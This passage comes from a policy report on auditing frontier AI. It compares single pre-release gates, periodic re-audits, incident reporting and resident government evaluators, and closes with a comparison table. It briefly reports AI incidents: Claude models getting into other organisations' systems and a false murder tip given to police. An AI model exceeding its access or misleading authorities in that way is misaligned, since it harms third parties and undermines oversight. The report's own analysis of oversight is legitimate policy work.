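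The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the system is. A dangerous model could pass a level 1 audit and fail at level 2 because the auditors had more time to find the problem. Buyers could easily misunderstand this, so "audited to level 2" should never appear without the conclusion. Four days were enough for the UK AI Security Institute to show what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. The extra months matter more for claims that something is absent, or that the company follows its own procedures.

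### A single gate and repeated audits

Governments are now deciding who should do this work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so companies may choose their auditors before they know all the standards the auditors will apply. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raises a fair question about who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from strict rules about who may do them.

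The simplest arrangement is a single gate, a test that each model undergoes before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

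Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each evaluation takes one team ten weeks. Evaluating all 20 models would take 200 team-weeks, about a year's work for four teams. With only two teams, half the models would be released without a completed evaluation. The MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would make the check much stronger by requiring approval before release. A shortage of testers would then delay releases, and the companies would press for quicker approvals.

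Even a well-staffed inspection at the point of sale can reveal little about a model that changes later. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would therefore have required audits twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Private organisations licensed by CAISI would have done them. Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for two of the draft's backers, argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology replies, in effect, that a government service could be faster to set up and more independent, since it would have only about five frontier companies to examine.

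Auditing twice a year is slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a version could be released and replaced between audits. If a fault starts at a random moment, the next audit would begin three months later, on average.

Requiring a new audit when a model changes would fill some of the gap. Rep. Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to define a "substantial" modification of a model (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). California already requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model, and to review their safety frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The yearly review doesn't renew the test results, so a buyer should check the dates of both.

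Private auditors may also lose next year's contract if they write a harsh report about a developer that chooses and pays them. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act would have GAO, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the AI companies. Another remedy, proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, is to use federally funded research centres, whose sponsoring agreements restrict the outside work they can take.

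### Incident reports and resident evaluators

Incident reporting is cheaper than auditing and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, so the government could learn from near misses. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took about twelve weeks to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip, and a deadline that started on discovery would not have made the company find it sooner. As with the list of possible arms violations, the company that reports the most incidents may also be the most careful.

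The most intrusive option puts evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the aim is to bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

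*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would instead rely on independent organisations for testing.

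Testing before internal use covers the developer's own use of a model, which no check at the point of sale can do. In the four cases where Claude models got into other organisations' systems, Anthropic was running the models itself, and no customer was involved. An evaluator based at the developer could also read the logs during an experiment and ask an engineer why a safeguard was off.

An evaluator who shares an office with the developers for two years may come to share their assumptions or hope to work for them. If the government pays evaluators, it can reduce this risk by periodically moving them between companies, but each move takes away someone who knows the systems. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $20 million a year, assuming $400,000 each including overheads. LawAI reports that the Great American AI Act would have authorised five times that amount, $100 million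 a year, for CAISI. Finding 50 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, because the companies would also want to hire them.

The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

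| Option | Access and cost | Threat to independence | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | Brief access to one version; a new cost for every release | Pressure to approve quickly | Known dangerous capabilities, while the developer can still hold the model back | Later changes and actual use |
| Periodic re-audit | Weeks or months of tests, documents and interviews; the cost recurs | The developer may choose and pay the auditor | Neglected procedures and gradual drift | Brief faults, and versions that come and go between audits |
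| Incident reporting | Only what the company sends; cheap | The company decides how hard to look | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Unnoticed harm, and how common a fault is |
| Resident evaluators | Continuous access inside the company; permanent specialist staff | Familiarity, and hopes of a job | Dangerous internal use, and changes before release | What customers do on their own servers |

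The ministry runs its agent on its own servers, so an evaluator at the supplier's headquarters would never see the asylum letters. She might learn that a new version leaks more documents and have the supplier warn its customers. Ministry staff would still have to count the letters, pay the clerks who check the sample, and notice on 15 May that the audit had expired.
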